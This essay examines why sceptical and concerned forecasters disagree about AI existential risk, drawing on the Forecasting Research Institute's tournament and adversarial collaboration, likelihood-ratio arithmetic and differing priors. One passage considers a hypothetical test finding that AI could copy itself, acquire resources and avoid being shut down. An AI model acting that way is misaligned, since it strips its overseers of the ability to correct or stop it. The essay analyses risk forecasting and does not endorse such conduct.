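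She can also go wrong without accepting a single bad argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten sound and independent considerations about AI risk. Five point towards catastrophe with a ratio of 1.5 each, and five point away from it equally strongly. They cancel out, so a person with a prior of 10% who knows all ten should stay at 10%. But an alarmed person who looks for support and finds only the first five will reach 46%, and a calm person who finds only the other five will reach 1.4%, even if both correctly weigh every argument they find.

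If this is why people disagree about AI, they should share their arguments with one another. The alarmed person should then lower their probability of catastrophe, and the calm one should raise theirs.

### What happened when people exchanged arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this remedy twice. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions). The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

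Critics said that the participants hadn't engaged enough or hadn't heard the best case for alarm. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the two groups that took part: 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned, mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject. Both groups read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view.

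The forecasters predicted whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent loss of control that left most people alive wouldn't count.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
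| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their forecasts | 5, plus one correcting a typing error | 0 |
| Lowered their forecasts | 4 | 6 |

Arguments seem to have changed the forecasts even less than the table suggests. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their forecasts said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction.

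Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main explanation for the disagreement, because each group could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive.

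The lack of movement doesn't show that the participants were being irrational. The sceptics had all taken part in the earlier tournament, and the concerned group worked on the subject, so both had probably already taken many of the arguments into account. The study also included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from it how ordinary people would respond.

Debunking a single intuition seems unlikely to settle the dispute. A concerned person at 25% who discarded an alarm intuition with a likelihood ratio of 3 would fall to 10%, which is still a hundred times the sceptics' starting median of 0.1%. A sceptic would need about five independent intuitions of that strength to go from 0.1% to 20%.

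### Why they stayed apart

Karger and colleagues suspect that people in the first tournament looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought. They argue that this is easier when nobody can check a forecast for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

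The first of these findings is weak evidence of rationalisation, because someone who thinks the danger will come from systems not yet built should, even without rationalising, make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The second is stronger evidence, because it shows these people making a mistake about something they could have checked.

One reader of the institute's summary thinks the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind. Its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right about AI, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. Another reader responds to the complaint that the concerned group relies too much on long theoretical arguments. He says that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Koçak and colleagues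 found a small difference of this kind on the podcast, where pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones had 5.47.

A third reader suggests testing for special pleading by checking whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments about other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they are probably defending a conclusion they already wanted. The same test would work on sceptics who reject such arguments about AI but accept them in economics.

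The two groups also started from different priors. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that complicated chains of events seldom happen as predicted. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something cleverer than themselves. A debunking argument that returns everyone to their priors does not resolve this disagreement.

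Disagreement can persist even when people interpret new evidence in much the same way. Participants considered whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic with the alias Flint said that such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 1.1% to 1.3%. Riley, from the concerned group, would go from 30% to 35%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of roughly 1.2 and 1.3, so the two would give the finding almost the same weight, but the gap between their forecasts would grow in percentage points.

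Some concerned participants thought the finding would *lower* the risk, because governments would respond to it. Bourget and Mendelovici describe a case with the same structure. Vera's A+ is evidence that she is a good student, and being a good student is evidence that a graduate school will admit her. But if the teacher who gave her the grade also blocks his best students from admission, the grade is no evidence that she will get in. Similarly, a dangerous ability is evidence of a dangerous system, and a dangerous system makes catastrophe more likely, but discovering the ability might still lower the risk.

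Many participants also said that they would change their forecasts if their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a change among those they trust as a sign of surprising new information. That is sensible if the peers have each learned something. But if they are all watching one another, a few people who change their minds after one talk could move the whole group, and every member would treat that talk as new evidence each time another colleague's forecast changed.

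### Calm about this century

Despite their 0.12% estimate, the sceptics gave a median 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in people's well-being. Both groups also gave a roughly 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

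Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics expected serious danger but thought it would come later, so attributing their calm to experience with harmless chatbots would leave most of it unexplained.

Events have since tested a small part of these expectations. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI systems had reached that standard by 2025, so both forecasts were too late. Success at mathematics is weak evidence about whether an AI would harm anyone, but someone whose low estimate depends on powerful AI taking centuries to displace us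 should raise that estimate at least a little.

According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's later review of the tournament, the questions due to resolve in 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks. If they do, their record would be a reason to give their priors more weight. How much more is uncertain, because someone can predict the next eight years of AI well and still be wrong about the rest of the century.
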